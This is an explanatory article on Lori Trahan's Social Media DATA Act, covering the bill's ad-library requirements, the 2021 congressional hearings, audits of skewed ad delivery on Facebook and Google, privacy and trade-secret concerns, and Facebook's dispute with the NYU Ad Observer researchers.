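# Lori Trahan's Social Media DATA Act and researchers' access to advertising data

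## The bill, its sponsor and its fate in Congress

The Social Media Disclosure and Transparency of Advertisements Act of 2021, or Social Media DATA Act, was a bill in the US House of Representatives. It would have required the largest platforms to keep searchable libraries of the ads they run and open them to academic researchers and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. A House subcommittee held a hearing on it and six other bills in December 2021, but the bill went no further.

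The bill's sponsor, Lori Trahan, is a Democrat who represents Massachusetts's Third District. She began as a congressional aide, became an executive at a technology company and first ran for office in 2018, according to her office's *Biography*. In 2021 she sat on the House Subcommittee on Consumer Protection and Commerce, which would be the first panel to consider a bill of this kind.

### Targeted ads and ad libraries

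A newspaper prints much the same ads in every copy, so anyone who buys one can see what a landlord or a candidate is telling the public. Online advertising mostly works differently. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want advertising transparency from Big Tech* (2021) explained that marketers and technology companies compile data about internet users and aim ads at precise audiences, a practice that has troubled Congress since the 2016 presidential election. Targeting means choosing the people an ad is meant for, which the advertiser or the platform can do, while delivery refers to which people the platform actually shows it to. People who are not shown an ad have no particular reason to suspect that it exists.

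An ad library is a searchable database of the ads a platform has run, with facts about each one. Facebook already kept one voluntarily in 2021, the Facebook Ad Library, but Hendrix (2021), in *Document*, an article for the nonprofit outlet Tech Policy Press, judged that Trahan's bill would force platforms to disclose much more detail. Facebook also took applications from researchers who wanted data on political ads from the 2020 election. Digiday's *Cheat Sheet* reported that Orestis Papakyriakopoulos, a researcher at Princeton University, had applied months earlier and was still waiting when the bill came out. His is only one case, but it shows the weakness of a voluntary arrangement, in which the company decides what to release, to whom and when.

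### What Trahan wanted to fix

The *Fact Sheet* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan makes the case for the bill. It acknowledges that online advertising has been good for small and medium-sized businesses, but says that fraudsters and other bad actors exploit the opacity of ad targeting. It adds that only Google, Facebook and the other dominant platforms hold the data that would reveal this abuse, and that they have routinely refused to give researchers the data they need. The abuses it lists include housing providers who arrange for mostly white buyers to see homes in the best school districts, fraudulent addiction clinics that seek out vulnerable patients, and predatory for-profit colleges that target veterans.

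The document gives no references for these assertions and no figures for how common any of the abuses is. One could hardly expect good figures when the complaint is that outsiders cannot count such ads, but without them the bill's supporters were arguing from known cases to a problem of unknown size.

The examples also differ in what an ad library could do about them. Housing discrimination and fraud are already illegal, so a library would help catch people breaking existing law. High-interest credit cards marketed to older women, which are on the same list, may be lawful, and for those ads a library could only give legislators evidence for deciding whether to change the rules. A discriminatory housing ad can look entirely innocent because the discrimination is in who gets to see it, so a library that stored only the picture and the text would miss it.

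In a press release that Hendrix quoted, Trahan accused platforms like Google and Facebook of profiting "hand over fist" from targeted ads while bad actors used the lack of transparency to hurt consumers. At the December hearing she gave a more personal reason, saying she worried that one of her two young daughters might watch a video of a favorite athlete and get an ad for a dangerous weight-loss supplement.

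### The two parts of the bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Social Media DATA Act* (2021) orders the FTC to write regulations, within 180 days of enactment, that require covered platforms to maintain ad libraries. Covered platforms are consumer-facing sites and apps that sell advertising space and had more than 100 million monthly active users in most of the previous twelve months. Each library would hold the ads of every advertiser who spent $500 or more in a calendar year, political or not, with data on targeting, audience and cost. The bill also requires the FTC to set up a working group of researchers, privacy advocates, company representatives and others to advise on what else platforms should share with researchers and on what terms. It authorizes $2 million in each of two years for the regulations and the working group.

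Rebekah Tromble, who directed the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics at George Washington University, called the bill a great first step but thought its working group was "in many ways even more important than the ad data" because it could address the larger questions of data access.

Nine organizations backed the bill at its introduction. Two of them, Common Sense and the Campaign for Commercial Free Childhood, work on children and media, and the Anti-Defamation League fights antisemitism and other bigotry. The rest were Accountable Tech, Decode Democracy, Media Alliance, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the Center for Digital Democracy. No platform or advertisers' association joined them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan collected the supporters' reasons in *What They're Saying*, and they do not entirely agree. Tracy Rosenberg of Media Alliance feared that targeted ads use people's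 most personal characteristics to manipulate them. James Steyer of Common Sense complained that nobody knows "how or whether they even work". Both concerns are good reasons to want the data, but if the ads turned out not to work, some of the fears about manipulation would weaken, as would the claims used to sell the ads.

The libraries also worried advertisers. Digiday pointed out that records of whom a company targets and what it pays could expose its campaign strategies. Limiting access to academic researchers and the FTC reduces that risk, but only to the extent that the researchers keep the data from competitors.

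### From introduction to the December hearing

Trahan introduced the bill on May 20, 2021, with Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat on the same subcommittee. It went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that day and to that subcommittee on May 31. It eventually had 23 cosponsors, including Castor, all Democrats, according to ProPublica's *H.R.3451*.

The subcommittee considered the bill on December 9, 2021, along with six others. A week earlier, another subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee had heard from Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked the company's internal research, and her name came up throughout the December 9 hearing. Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who chaired the full committee, argued that the public learned what happened inside tech companies only when a whistleblower came forward, and presented access to ad libraries as one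 way to get the information without one. *Holding Big Tech Accountable* (2024), the committee's published transcript, records the exchanges.

Two of the six witnesses endorsed the ad bill by name in their opening statements. Jonathan Greenblatt, who ran the Anti-Defamation League, pointed out that Facebook had cut off a New York University researcher that August, and said platforms should not be able to thwart outside research "at their whim". Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies misinformation, said the bill would give independent researchers the access they need to spot dangerous trends.

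Trahan used her five minutes to ask about the reasoning behind two of the bill's choices. She asked Nathalie Maréchal of Ranking Digital Rights, a group that grades technology companies on their policies, why researchers should see all ads instead of only political ones. Maréchal answered that nobody can clearly separate political ads from other ads, and gave the example of an oil company's ad about its commitment to green energy. Even if people agreed on a definition, she did not trust platforms to apply it. Ads that aren't political can also do harm, as when a housing ad is targeted so that Black users cannot see it.

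Trahan then asked why an ad library should describe the people who saw an ad as well as the people the advertiser wanted to reach. Maréchal said that if the two groups differ, either the platform is charging for a service it did not deliver, or it is optimizing the audience beyond what the advertiser asked for, often in discriminatory ways. There are other possible explanations, since a rival advertiser may outbid the first one for some users, but her point still holds because nobody can tell which explanation is right without data on both groups.

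Later Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat and cosponsor, asked why companies had resisted sharing this data. Maréchal thought that they police ads even worse than users' posts, run many ads that break the law or their own rules, and do not want to get caught. No company was there to dispute this, and TikTok had declined one of the Republicans' witness slots.

Trahan closed by telling colleagues that she had started a library of her own political ads on her official website, with all the data the bill would require, and invited them to join her. This was largely a gesture and did little to test the bill's feasibility, since posting one's own ads is much easier than running a library for millions of advertisers. But it showed that at least one advertiser was willing to publish the information that Digiday thought others would want to protect.

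### The Republican objection

The two senior Republicans at the hearing complained about the order in which Congress was legislating, and neither mentioned the ad bill. Gus Bilirakis of Florida, the subcommittee's ranking Republican, hoped the bills would be "a precursor, and not a substitute" for a national privacy and data security law, and warned of unintended consequences if Congress legislated on privacy piece by piece. Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, his counterpart on the full committee, went further, saying the bills would create conflicting rules on how companies use, collect and share data, and that the confusion would strengthen the big technology companies and hurt small businesses.

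Jessica Rich was the most expert supporter of this position. She had spent more than 26 years at the FTC, the last four as head of its Bureau of Consumer Protection, and had wanted stronger privacy law for two decades. She argued that consumers cannot learn their rights when those rights vary by state, industry and type of data, and that large platforms can better afford to comply with the many different laws than small firms can. In her view, a comprehensive law could at least partly address discrimination, manipulative design, children's safety and other problems, and would achieve more than adding requirements sector by sector.

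On the whole, these arguments do not apply well to Trahan's bill. Its duties fall on platforms with over 100 million monthly users, so a small business could not breach them, although one that spent $500 a year on ads would have its ads included in the library. The bill requires data that platforms already gather in the ordinary course of business and does not say what data a company may collect about its users. Most importantly, the provisions Rich described for a privacy law, such as a person's right to see, correct or delete data, concern people's control over their own information. Congress could pass all of them and still leave researchers unable to find out who saw a housing ad. The two issues do overlap where the libraries would describe audiences by race or political affiliation, and someone who puts privacy first could reasonably want those safeguards settled in advance. But that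 concern is about how to write the ad bill, and it is a weak reason to fold the bill into other legislation.

The two sides were also closer than the speeches suggest. When Bilirakis asked the witnesses whether they would support a comprehensive national privacy law, all six said yes, two of them with conditions. One Republican, Kelly Armstrong of North Dakota, raised a much more drastic option than making platforms disclose their ads. He asked whether Congress should restrict targeted advertising, or ban it for children, and cited a 2019 study which found that publishers earn only about four percent more from an ad when they have a user's tracking cookie. Maréchal, too, thought a ban on what she called surveillance advertising would do more than any other single measure to change the platforms' incentives.

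### After the hearing

The subcommittee never held a markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to advance it. LegiScan's *US HB3451* says the bill died in committee and lists the referral of May 31, 2021 as its last action. Democrats had the majority and chose what the committee voted on, so Republican reluctance cannot be the whole explanation. But the bill had no Republican cosponsors, which would have been a serious handicap in the Senate, where most legislation needs sixty votes.

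Trahan does not appear to have reintroduced the Social Media DATA Act in either of the Congresses since. Other bills have since included a mandatory ad library, among them a Senate proposal on platform transparency that the Office of Sen. Coons (2026) described in January 2026.

Trahan was still on the Energy and Commerce Committee as of September 2026, according to her office's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), and her website still linked to a "Digital Ads Library". The tracking site Legilist lists her and Castor on the Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade, which Bilirakis chairs, in the Congress that began in January 2025.

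## What the ad libraries would have to contain

The bill lists thirteen kinds of information that each library would have to hold. Four identify the ad and its buyer: the advertiser's legal name and identification number, a copy of the ad, the languages in it and the category the platform puts it in (such as politics, housing, jobs or apparel). A fifth is the platform's advertising policies, which researchers need to tell whether an ad broke the platform's rules.

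The platform would have to disclose the method used to target each ad, such as an uploaded list of people, a ready-made category of users, or keywords, whether the advertiser or the platform chose it. It would also have to describe both the intended audience and the people who saw the ad by age, gender, location, race, ethnicity, political affiliation and interests. The library would include the number of views, the dates and times when the ad first and last ran, the budget, the amount paid, and how often people shared, liked or clicked on the ad. It would also include the optimization objective, which is the result the advertiser asked the platform to maximize, such as reach or traffic.

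Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, praised this list for its precision. Companies would know what to hand over, and researchers would have a clear legal basis for using it.

### Limits on scope

The $500 threshold applies to the advertiser rather than to each ad, so the library would include a large retailer's $5 test ad but might omit a small landlord's entire year of advertising. The bill doesn't specify whether the $500 means spending on one platform or on all of them, or whether the library must include January ads from an advertiser that reaches the threshold in November.

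The limit to data collected "in the ordinary course of business" keeps compliance costs low and avoids making companies gather more personal data for the sake of transparency. But platforms would have no duty to collect information they don't already have.

The platform also defines the ad categories and could make them too broad to be useful. This would do more damage in a library of only political ads, which would leave out any political ad that was mislabeled. If the library held all ads, a researcher could still find that ad by searching the text.

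The bill leaves three matters to FTC rules: how to treat ads that the advertiser deletes or the platform blocks, how soon an ad must appear in the library, and how long it must stay. The *Section-by-Section*, a summary of the bill from Rep. Trahan's office, repeats these questions without suggesting answers. The answers would greatly affect what researchers could learn from the library. For example, a researcher would want to see a fraudulent clinic's ad that the platform took down after a day. If the rules let platforms leave out such ads, the library would understate how common they are, especially where the problem was worst.

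### How delivery departs from targeting

When someone opens Facebook, it holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula that Meta, Facebook's parent company, uses to pick the winner. An ad's total value is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, plus a score for the ad's quality. An advertiser can therefore aim an ad at men and women equally and still reach mostly men, either because the software predicts that men are more likely to click or because other advertisers bid more for women.

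Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, showed that this happens on Facebook. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads, holding the target audience fixed while they varied the budget, the text or the picture. Facebook reported the gender of the people who saw an ad but not their race, so the researchers uploaded lists of North Carolina voters, whose public records include race. They took white voters from one group of media markets and Black voters from another, so that a viewer's location revealed the viewer's race. (About 10% of delivery fell outside those markets.)

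Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while the audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female and the audience for taxi job ads was 75% Black, even though the targeting was identical. These were the most extreme results, but the researchers found significant skew in housing ads too. To check whether viewers' reactions were the cause, they made some pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square while the software could still read the image. The ads still went to different audiences. Budget also affected who saw an ad. The audience for the same ad was over 55% male on a very low daily budget and under 45% male on a high one.

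A platform could answer that lumber ads go to men because more men are qualified for the work. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested this by pairing ads for similar jobs at employers with different shares of men and women. By the figures they used, 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. In all three runs, Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a larger share of men than the Instacart ad, and it skewed paired ads for software and sales jobs in the same way. On LinkedIn, they found no significant skew in eight of nine runs. When they changed the Facebook objective from conversions, which favors people likely to respond, to reach, the gaps narrowed but remained significant in seven of nine runs.

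Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing ads, Meta now adjusts bids during a campaign so that the people who see an ad resemble those eligible to see it. Imana, Shen and colleagues tested this with 36 pairs of ads, running the same ad with and without the adjustment in each pair. They measured the share of views that would have to move between groups to match the eligible audience. In all 18 tests for race, that share was above 10% without the adjustment and below 10% with it. In 15 of the 18 tests for gender, it was below 5% even without the adjustment.

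The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging across the ads that ran with the adjustment on. That assumes the system works, so the experiment is stronger evidence that Meta changed delivery than that it changed delivery correctly. The adjustment also had a much smaller effect outside housing, the only area the settlement covers. A hair-product ad went to an audience that was 43–44% Black when the researchers labeled it as housing, 55–60% when they labeled it as a job or credit ad, and 60–65% with no adjustment.

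The newest audit, *Into the Unknown*, found a skew on Google. Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a state agency that had run two search campaigns for small-business resources over 31 weeks in 2024. The campaigns differed only in their objective. Among users whose gender Google had inferred, men accounted for 55% of views in the campaign that maximized clicks and 48.6% in the one that maximized conversions, which here meant further clicks within the agency's site. Five points above an even split is a much smaller skew than the one for the lumber jobs, but nobody picked this ad for its stereotypes, and the agency wanted an even split.

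These results explain why the bill includes budgets, objectives and dates. Without them, a researcher cannot tell a biased platform from an advertiser with a small budget.

Even with all thirteen items, a gap between the targeted audience and the actual one would not prove that the platform's software caused it. The experimenters could run two ads at the same time to the same people, so that outside influences affected both, while a library only records the ads that advertisers chose to run. But a big enough library would contain many pairs of similar ads, such as two ads for driver jobs with the same targeting, dates and objective and similar budgets. Outside researchers don't have this data now. Alan Mislove of Northeastern University, who worked on the 2019 experiments, told a congressional hearing in September 2021 that researchers who run ads can study only what happens to their own.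 His team had spent more than $25,000 on ads, according to the hearing transcript, the House Science Committee's *The Disinformation Black Box* (2022).

The bill has a weakness here because it counts views rather than people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times, so that its delivery is equal between men and women when measured by views.

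### The same-method rule

The bill would also make platforms use the same method to calculate the demographics of the targeted audience and of the audience that saw the ad. Comparing the two audiences depends on this rule, which Trahan's office left out of its summary.

Suppose an employer aims a job ad at an audience that is 50% women according to users' profiles. The platform then reports that 38% of the people who saw it were women, using an algorithm that guesses gender from behavior. The apparent skew is 12 points, but if the algorithm undercounts women by 10 points, the true share is 48% and the skew is only 2 points. Had the platform used the algorithm for both audiences, it would have reported 40% and 38%, and the 2-point gap would have been correct despite the undercount.

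The error cancels out completely only if it is equally large in both audiences, and usually it won't be. Suppose an algorithm mistakes one woman in five for a man but labels every man correctly. It will report 40% women for an audience that is 50% women, and 24% for one that is 30% women, so a true gap of 20 points is measured as 16. In general, if the algorithm mislabels a share *a* of women and a share *b* of men, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*.

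*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) proves a similar result for audits that compare pairs of ads. Under the paper's assumptions, guessed demographics never create a skew where there is none, but they make a real one look smaller and can hide it when the sample is small. The researchers used a standard method to guess the race of 100,000 North Carolina voters from their names and locations. When they accepted any guess with a probability above 50%, about 47% of the people labeled Black were white.

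So the same-method rule protects platforms from false accusations better than it protects users from undetected skew. Auditors can correct for much of the problem if they know the error rates, but the thirteen items don't include them. The FTC could add them, since the bill lets it update the list.

### What voluntary libraries left out

Laura Edelson, then a doctoral student at New York University, testified at the September 2021 hearing that Facebook's archive of political ads was missing more than 100,000 ads (Edelson 2021, *Testimony of Laura Edelson*). Her team found the gap using ads that about 16,000 volunteers saw and shared through a browser extension. Facebook also deliberately excluded ads from organizations it considered news publishers, and posts that advertisers paid influencers to promote.

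The figure of 100,000 is a minimum, because the volunteers saw only a very small fraction of Facebook's ads, as Edelson told The Markup. It doesn't give an error rate, since Facebook carried millions of political ads a year and people who install a research tool may not see typical ones.

Mislove testified that for other ads, Facebook's library gave only coarse statistics on those still running, with no breakdown of who saw them. According to a letter from the Office of Sen. Warner (2021), the political ad data that Facebook offered approved researchers reportedly covered only the three months before the 2020 election and left out ads that fewer than 100 people saw. The hearing briefing from U.S. Congress (2021) listed view counts, audience characteristics and archives of nonpolitical ads among the things researchers wanted. Trahan's bill would have required all of these.

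### Ads and facts that would still escape

The bill covers every kind of ad, including the supplement ad that Trahan feared her daughter might see, so platforms would not have to decide which ads are political. But it does not settle what counts as an ad. When a supplement company pays an athlete to praise its pills in an ordinary post, the platform has nothing to record because it hasn't sold any advertising. Mozilla, which had studied political influencers on TikTok, criticized the bill for not addressing such posts. If the company then pays the platform to show the post more widely, the post becomes an ad and belongs in the library, though the library would not list the athlete's fee.

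The $500 threshold exempts more advertising than it seems to. The $20 ads in the 2025 tests of Meta's system got about 1,500 views each, and at that rate an advertiser could buy about 37,000 views for $499. That is very few for a national brand, but a landlord with two apartments could fill both and never appear in the library. A fraudster could also spread the spending over several accounts to stay under the threshold. The threshold keeps hobbyists' and local clubs' ads out of a federal scheme, which is a fair reason to have it. It probably saves the platforms little work, since they presumably hold the same records for small advertisers as for large ones.

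Race is the hardest case. A platform that neither asks for its users' race nor estimates it could leave that part of the description blank, and the library would contain no direct evidence of the racial discrimination in housing that Trahan's office complained of. Meta now estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes to comply with its settlement. Lawyers could argue over whether an estimate made to comply with a settlement counts as part of the ordinary course of business, and in any case Meta needs it only for the kinds of ads that it adjusts. The clause also gives other platforms a reason never to measure race. Researchers might use location data instead, since neighborhoods differ in their racial makeup, but only if the FTC made platforms report location in enough detail.

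### Could the library expose individuals?

Disclosing ad targeting in more detail makes the privacy problem worse. Mozilla warned that the targeting criteria of very narrowly aimed ads could identify the people who received them.

Suppose a clinic aims an ad at the twelve women over 60 in one rural ZIP code whom the platform lists as interested in addiction recovery. Even if the library names none of them, reporting that eleven are white and one is Black may allow anyone who knows the town to identify the Black woman and learn that the platform lists her as interested in addiction recovery. If the library reports that all twelve belong to the same party, it reveals each woman's political affiliation.

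Mislove told the committee that user privacy was no reason to give researchers less than advertisers already get, because those statistics are only fractions, such as the share of men in an ad's audience. His argument holds when 12,000 people see an ad, but fails when only twelve do.

A library could withhold figures for small audiences, but such minimums are easy to get around. LinkedIn would not estimate the size of an audience below 300, but Imana and colleagues worked it out by requesting estimates for overlapping audiences and subtracting. A library with a minimum of 100 would have the same flaw. If the clinic ran one ad to 150 women including the twelve, and another to the other 138, a reader could subtract the second ad's figures from the first's to get the figures for the twelve. Withholding data also harms research, because narrowly aimed ads are often the ones most worth studying.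 LinkedIn hid the location of recipients in counties where an ad had reached only one or two people, which left the researchers unable to infer the gender of 31% to over 43% of the recipients they checked.

They recommended differential privacy instead, which adds a measured amount of random noise so that published figures reveal almost nothing about any one person. The noise would obscure the figures for an audience of twelve, as it should, but would hardly matter for an audience of 12,000. Noise in the statistics would not disguise the clinic's targeting criteria, so the library would have to describe those more vaguely too.

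The bill's working group could have considered noise and minimum group sizes, but it would have reported too late to inform the library rules. The FTC had to issue those rules within 180 days of enactment, while the group's reports could have arrived about fifteen months after enactment. The FTC could have written its own safeguards in the meantime, but the bill did not require any.

### Could rivals learn advertisers' strategies?

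Even Brian Britt, a University of Alabama researcher who might have benefited from the bill, shared the advertisers' fear of leaks when he spoke to Digiday. A mattress company, for example, might find after months of trials that its ads work best on people who have just moved. It would not want a competitor to learn that from a library, along with the budget and the number of clicks.

At the September hearing, Jay Obernolte of California, the subcommittee's senior Republican, defended platforms' right to protect the algorithms they had invested in. Bill Foster of Illinois, its Democratic chairman, agreed that trade secrets were a real concern but did not want them to become a broad excuse. Obernolte's point is a weak argument against this bill, which would make platforms disclose who saw an ad but not the code that selected those viewers.

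The advertisers have the better case, though much of the information they want to protect loses its value over time. The FTC could have used its power over timing to release the ad and its buyer's identity immediately, and the targeting and spending data some months later. Researchers following an election or a fast-moving fraud would get some of the data too late. But delaying the spending data would still be better than omitting it, since researchers need the amounts to rule out a small budget as the cause of a skew.

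## Who would get access, and Facebook's dispute with the NYU researchers

Researchers can get a platform's data in three ways. The company can grant access on its own terms, as Facebook did with its Ad Library and with CrowdTangle, a tool it owned for tracking how public posts spread. A law can require the company to give access, as Trahan's bill would have done. Or researchers can collect the data themselves, by scraping (running a program that copies a site's pages) or by data donation, in which volunteers share what the platform shows them.

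Access that a company grants is the simplest to use, but the company can take it away. Mislove told the September 2021 hearing that researchers were relying on "platforms' goodwill" to run studies at all, according to the House Science Committee's transcript. Collecting data independently avoids that problem but carries legal risk. Platforms' terms usually forbid scraping, and a company may decide that a data-donation project counts as scraping, as Facebook did in its dispute with New York University (NYU).

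### Who counts as an academic researcher

The House bill defines an academic researcher as an individual who conducts non-commercial research "in collaboration with an institution of higher education". It uses the definition of such an institution in section 101(a) of the Higher Education Act of 1965, which covers accredited public and nonprofit colleges in the US states and territories.

A doctoral student at such a college qualifies, since the bill asks for no degree or faculty post. A scholar in Berlin does not qualify through her own university, but the bill has no citizenship or residence test, so she could get access by working with a colleague at Northeastern. A nonprofit analyst or a journalist would also need a university partner. A platform might still object that a newspaper reporter's research is commercial because the newspaper sells the findings, though a nonprofit newsroom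 could answer that objection more easily.

The bill doesn't specify how much collaboration is enough or who would check. It might require a jointly run study, or only a professor's signature on the application. The FTC could have revised the definition, but as introduced it favored outsiders who knew a professor.

Mozilla objected that academic affiliation should not be the only test, because data journalists, unaffiliated researchers and some civil society groups are also important watchdogs. There is good evidence for this. The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, found through a data-donation project that Facebook still let advertisers target users by race, through proxy interests, after it had promised to stop. AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, shut down its own project after Facebook threatened legal action, as Edelson told the September hearing. AlgorithmWatch would have failed the bill's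 test both as a nonprofit and as a foreign organization.

University affiliation doesn't guarantee good conduct either. *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* (Carroll, 2021) recounts how, in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users from an academic's personality quiz. The best argument for the restriction is that universities have ethics boards that review research on people, while a newsroom or a small nonprofit may not. That justifies requiring ethical review, which a nonprofit could arrange, but not requiring a university affiliation. A later House bill, the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act, included researchers from nonprofits whose mission includes studying platforms' effects on society, according to a comparison of bills by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2022).

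### The extension and Facebook's first letter

The NYU researchers had the right affiliation, but it gave them no legal claim to any data. Edelson and Damon McCoy, a computer science professor, relied partly on what Facebook gave them and partly on Ad Observer, a browser extension. When Facebook showed a volunteer an ad, the extension sent the researchers a copy of the ad and of Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" explanation. The explanation might show that the advertiser had targeted "married men" or people interested in African-American culture. The team published its findings on a website, Ad Observatory, where local reporters from Wisconsin to Florida looked up the political ads running in their states.

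Facebook warned the team in the summer of 2020, before the launch, that the extension would break its terms, according to the company's main public statement on the case, *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (Clark, 2021). On October 16, 2020, it sent a cease-and-desist letter. The project had launched a month earlier and had more than 6,500 volunteers, according to Fox Business' *Facebook seeks shutdown of NYU research into political ad targeting* (2020). Facebook gave the researchers until November 30 to switch off the extension and delete the data that volunteers had donated.

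McCoy complained about losing a key source for studying election interference "in November, of all months". Clark later pointed out that the deadline fell well after Election Day, which weakens the suspicion that Facebook wanted to stop the project before the vote. But a legal threat 18 days before an election could still have scared off volunteers. Next TV's *House Dems Unsure of Facebook's Commitment to Election Security* (2020) reported that Pallone and two other senior Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked Facebook to work with the researchers on any privacy concerns.

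### The suspensions

The researchers kept the extension running past the deadline while they negotiated with Facebook. On August 3, 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of Edelson, McCoy and a lead engineer. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute (2021), a free-speech organization at Columbia University, Edelson had told the company hours earlier that she and McCoy were studying how disinformation spread on Facebook on January 6, the day of the attack on the Capitol. The timing looks bad for Facebook, but the company had been threatening action for more than nine months, and the institute's lawyers represented the two researchers.

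The effects of the suspension are harder to explain, because Ad Observer ran in the volunteers' browsers and kept working. The team lost its access to CrowdTangle and to the Ad Library's programming interface, both of which Facebook had supplied. If the extension was exposing people's private data, it continued to do so, and the suspension mainly stopped research that had nothing to do with the extension.

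### Whose privacy?

Facebook had serious reasons to be wary. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, it had paid the FTC $5 billion and accepted a consent decree, a binding settlement that required it to run a privacy program. Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist of the FTC, argued that any outside tool, even a carefully tested one, can leak data, and that such a leak would have much worse consequences for Facebook because of the decree.

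Clark charged that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected usernames, links to profiles and ad explanations, some of which were not public. He also said it gathered data about people who had never installed it or consented. Facebook also suggested that the extension could collect the names of users who had liked or commented on an ad.

Edelson replied that Ad Observer identified only paying advertisers, such as ExxonMobil or Biden for President. In her view, these were the non-consenting "users" Facebook meant, and their ads were already public. Mozilla's *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* supports her. Before recommending the extension, Mozilla reviewed its code and the screens on which volunteers gave consent. It found that the extension collected ads, targeting details and related data, but no personal posts and nothing about volunteers' friends.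 Volunteers could see everything the extension had collected from them and chose whether to give it demographic details.

Mozilla was not neutral, since it had repeatedly urged people to install Ad Observer. But the code was public, so if it collected the names of people who commented on ads, Facebook could have pointed to the lines that did so, but Clark's post cites none. Neither Mozilla's post nor Edelson's testimony addresses the charge of evading detection. If true, that charge would help show that the team broke Facebook's terms, but not that anyone's privacy suffered.

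The extension could reveal personal information, mostly about the volunteers. For example, an ad aimed at people interested in African-American culture suggests something about whoever receives it, but the volunteers had agreed to share that information. The advertisers had not agreed to reveal their targeting, but that is a commercial secret, whereas Facebook was defending the suspensions as a way to protect its users.

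In *Facebook, NYU, and the "risks" of public interest research*, Tromble (2021) accepted Chilson's point that Ad Observer increased Facebook's legal risk, but argued that so did every business with access to Facebook's data and every company that scraped the site for profit. She asked why Facebook would act against one of the least risky cases when it could have demanded regular independent audits of the tool. Tromble had co-written an open letter calling for the researchers' reinstatement, so she was taking a side. Still, her question is a good one, and the risk of a leak does not explain Facebook's choice.

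### What Facebook conceded

Clark wrote that Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order", which sounded as if the government had required the suspensions. Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne soon told Wired that the consent decree was not the reason for them. Bartz (2021) reported for Reuters that the decree required Facebook to have rules for a privacy program, and that the researchers had broken those rules.

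The FTC responded on August 5 with a letter to Mark Zuckerberg from Samuel Levine, the acting head of its Bureau of Consumer Protection. *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (Levine, 2021) called Facebook's original suggestion about the decree inaccurate. Levine wrote that the decree left Facebook free to make exceptions for honest research that served the public. He complained that Facebook had given the FTC no warning, a week after the company's general counsel had promised timely communication, and hoped it was not using privacy as a pretext.

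Facebook had therefore admitted that the suspensions were its own choice. But it did not concede that the extension was safe, and Levine did not find that it was. He wrote that it was not the FTC's role to resolve disputes between Facebook and third parties.

Senators Mark Warner, Amy Klobuchar and Chris Coons then sent Facebook a letter, which Warner's office published on August 9. They asked whether the non-consenting users were advertisers, what evidence Facebook had that the extension exposed anyone else, and whether the company would restore the accounts. They requested answers by August 20. The accounts were still suspended when Edelson testified on September 28. Neither side appears to have announced a settlement or gone to court.

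### Trahan's description of her bill

Days before Trahan discussed the case on September 17, the Wall Street Journal reported on Facebook's internal research about Instagram. According to one slide, 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made things worse when they were already unhappy with their bodies. In *Rep. Lori Trahan responds to WSJ report on Instagram*, an interview with Hendrix (2021), Trahan accused Facebook of doing everything possible to lock out researchers like those at NYU. She said its privacy argument "falls flat" when the data describes users only in aggregate. That is a fair defense of her ad library, except where audiences are very small, but not of Ad Observer, which collected the ads that individual people saw and had to rely on their consent.

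She also said her bill would create the conditions for platforms to "share raw data and internal studies with independent researchers". But the bill would not have brought the Instagram research to light, because the ad library is the only thing it would require platforms to share. Internal studies appear in the text once, in a list of nine kinds of information that a working group "may consider". The library could have shown which ads reached teenage girls, but not how Instagram's filters and comments made them feel.

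### The working group

The FTC would have had 60 days from enactment to hire two or three privacy and technology experts, and another 30 days to set up the group. Members would be unpaid and could include researchers, technologists, privacy and civil rights advocates, and representatives of social media companies, standards organizations and international data governance bodies.

Two reports were due within a year of the group's creation. The FTC would consult the group and publish one on what information platforms should give academic researchers and how those researchers should behave. The group would send the other to Congress. It could recommend when the law should require access, what legal protection companies might need when they share data, and how to penalize researchers who misuse it or try to re-identify people. The list doesn't mention the legal position of researchers who collect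 data without a company's permission, as the NYU team did, though the group could presumably have raised it anyway.

The working group could look beyond ads to how platforms rank and remove posts, archives of fake accounts and influence operations, and companies' experiments on their users. This helps explain why Tromble thought it might matter more than the ad data. In her August article, she argued that public interest research will probably lose for as long as platforms decide which uses of their data are acceptable. The working group, under the FTC, would have considered which uses are acceptable, and companies would have held only some of its seats.

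But platforms would not have had to follow either of the group's reports, and Congress would have needed to pass another law to put the recommendations into effect. Tromble's hopes for the group therefore depended on Congress, which never voted on the bill to create it.

### What the bill would have changed for the NYU team

Edelson and McCoy would have met the bill's definition of academic researchers. They would have had a legal right to the targeting information they built Ad Observer to collect, and to figures on spending and on who saw each ad. The library would have covered every advertiser above the $500 threshold, while the extension recorded only the ads its volunteers saw. Facebook could not legally have shut the team out of the library for producing embarrassing research. If it had, the bill gave the researchers no right to sue, so they would have had to persuade the FTC or a state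 attorney general to act.

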